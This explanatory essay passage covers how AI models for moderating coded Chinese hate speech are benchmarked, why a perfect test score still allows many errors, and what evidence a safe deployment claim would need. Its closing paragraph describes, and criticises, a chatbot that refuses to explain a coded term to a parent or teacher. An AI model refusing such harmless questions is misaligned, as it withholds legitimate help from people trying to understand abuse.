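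In one case, a comment section filled with the question "Has it been seven days?", which probably alludes to the mourning customs on the seventh day after a death. The question could be innocent coming from one person, but when hundreds of strangers send it to the same user, the pattern shows the hostility. According to GMT8 Press' *Douyin launches AI anti-cyberbullying initiative* (2026), Douyin responded to this kind of abuse by adding an AI agent to its existing detection models and human staff.

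### Good warnings, poor certificates

Recognition tests are useful as warnings. A single clear failure shows that a model can fail in that way, and developers can find it with little effort before release. They can also run the same items on each new version to check whether an update has made the model worse. If a model mislabels a well-known curse when asked about it directly, the developer has good reason to investigate before using the model on real posts.

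A poor score can be a false warning. A model that supports property rights in DogBench may have done nothing wrong, and a model that departs from a benchmark's definition of hate speech may be following a sensible definition of its own, so someone has to read the failures before acting on the score.

A high score is much harder to interpret than a clear failure, because even a perfect score leaves room for many errors. If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen items, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 500 items, that is 0.6%, which would mean 60,000 mistakes a day on a platform with 10 million daily posts.

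That calculation makes the generous assumption that the test items are a random sample of the platform's posts. Researchers usually choose them in other ways, with a different share of hateful posts and less context than on the platform. A different prompt could also change the result. When a platform starts to catch one coded term, some users will invent another, so a model's error rate can rise after release even if the model doesn't change.

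### What a deployment claim would need

A company that claims its model can safely moderate coded hate in Chinese would need evidence of this kind:

- Real posts from the platform, including a large random sample to measure false positives. With 10,000 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 0.6% would be uncertain by only about 0.15 percentage points either way. The separate set used to measure recall should include posts that the current filters missed, which reviewers can look for in user complaints and in random samples.
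- The context that the system will have in use, such as earlier messages, images and the number of accounts writing to the same person. If the system will see less than the annotators saw, the company should report how often the missing context changes the right answer.
- The cost of each kind of error, agreed before the test, with results for each affected group. WildGuard's treatment of reclaimed slurs shows why group results matter, since a platform with few such posts would hardly notice the problem in its average. Successful appeals can reveal some wrong removals, but many users never appeal.
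- Repeated tests, after every change to the model or the policy and at regular intervals in between. A fixed set of posts shows whether the system has changed, while a fresh set shows whether it can handle new slang.

Chance and Chang argue that companies should carry out such audits before deployment and send posts that depend on the speaker's identity to human reviewers. This would limit the damage from a weak model but bring back some of the labour costs that platforms hope to save. A trial in which the model labels live posts without removing any would let a company measure the errors and the extra work before any user is affected.

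If the same model also talks to users, the company would need to test its replies separately. That test should include harmless questions about coded terms, such as those from a parent who wants to know what a phrase means or a teacher preparing a lesson. A chatbot that refuses to explain "little fairy" to them avoids a harmful reply but fails to help people who are trying to understand the abuse.
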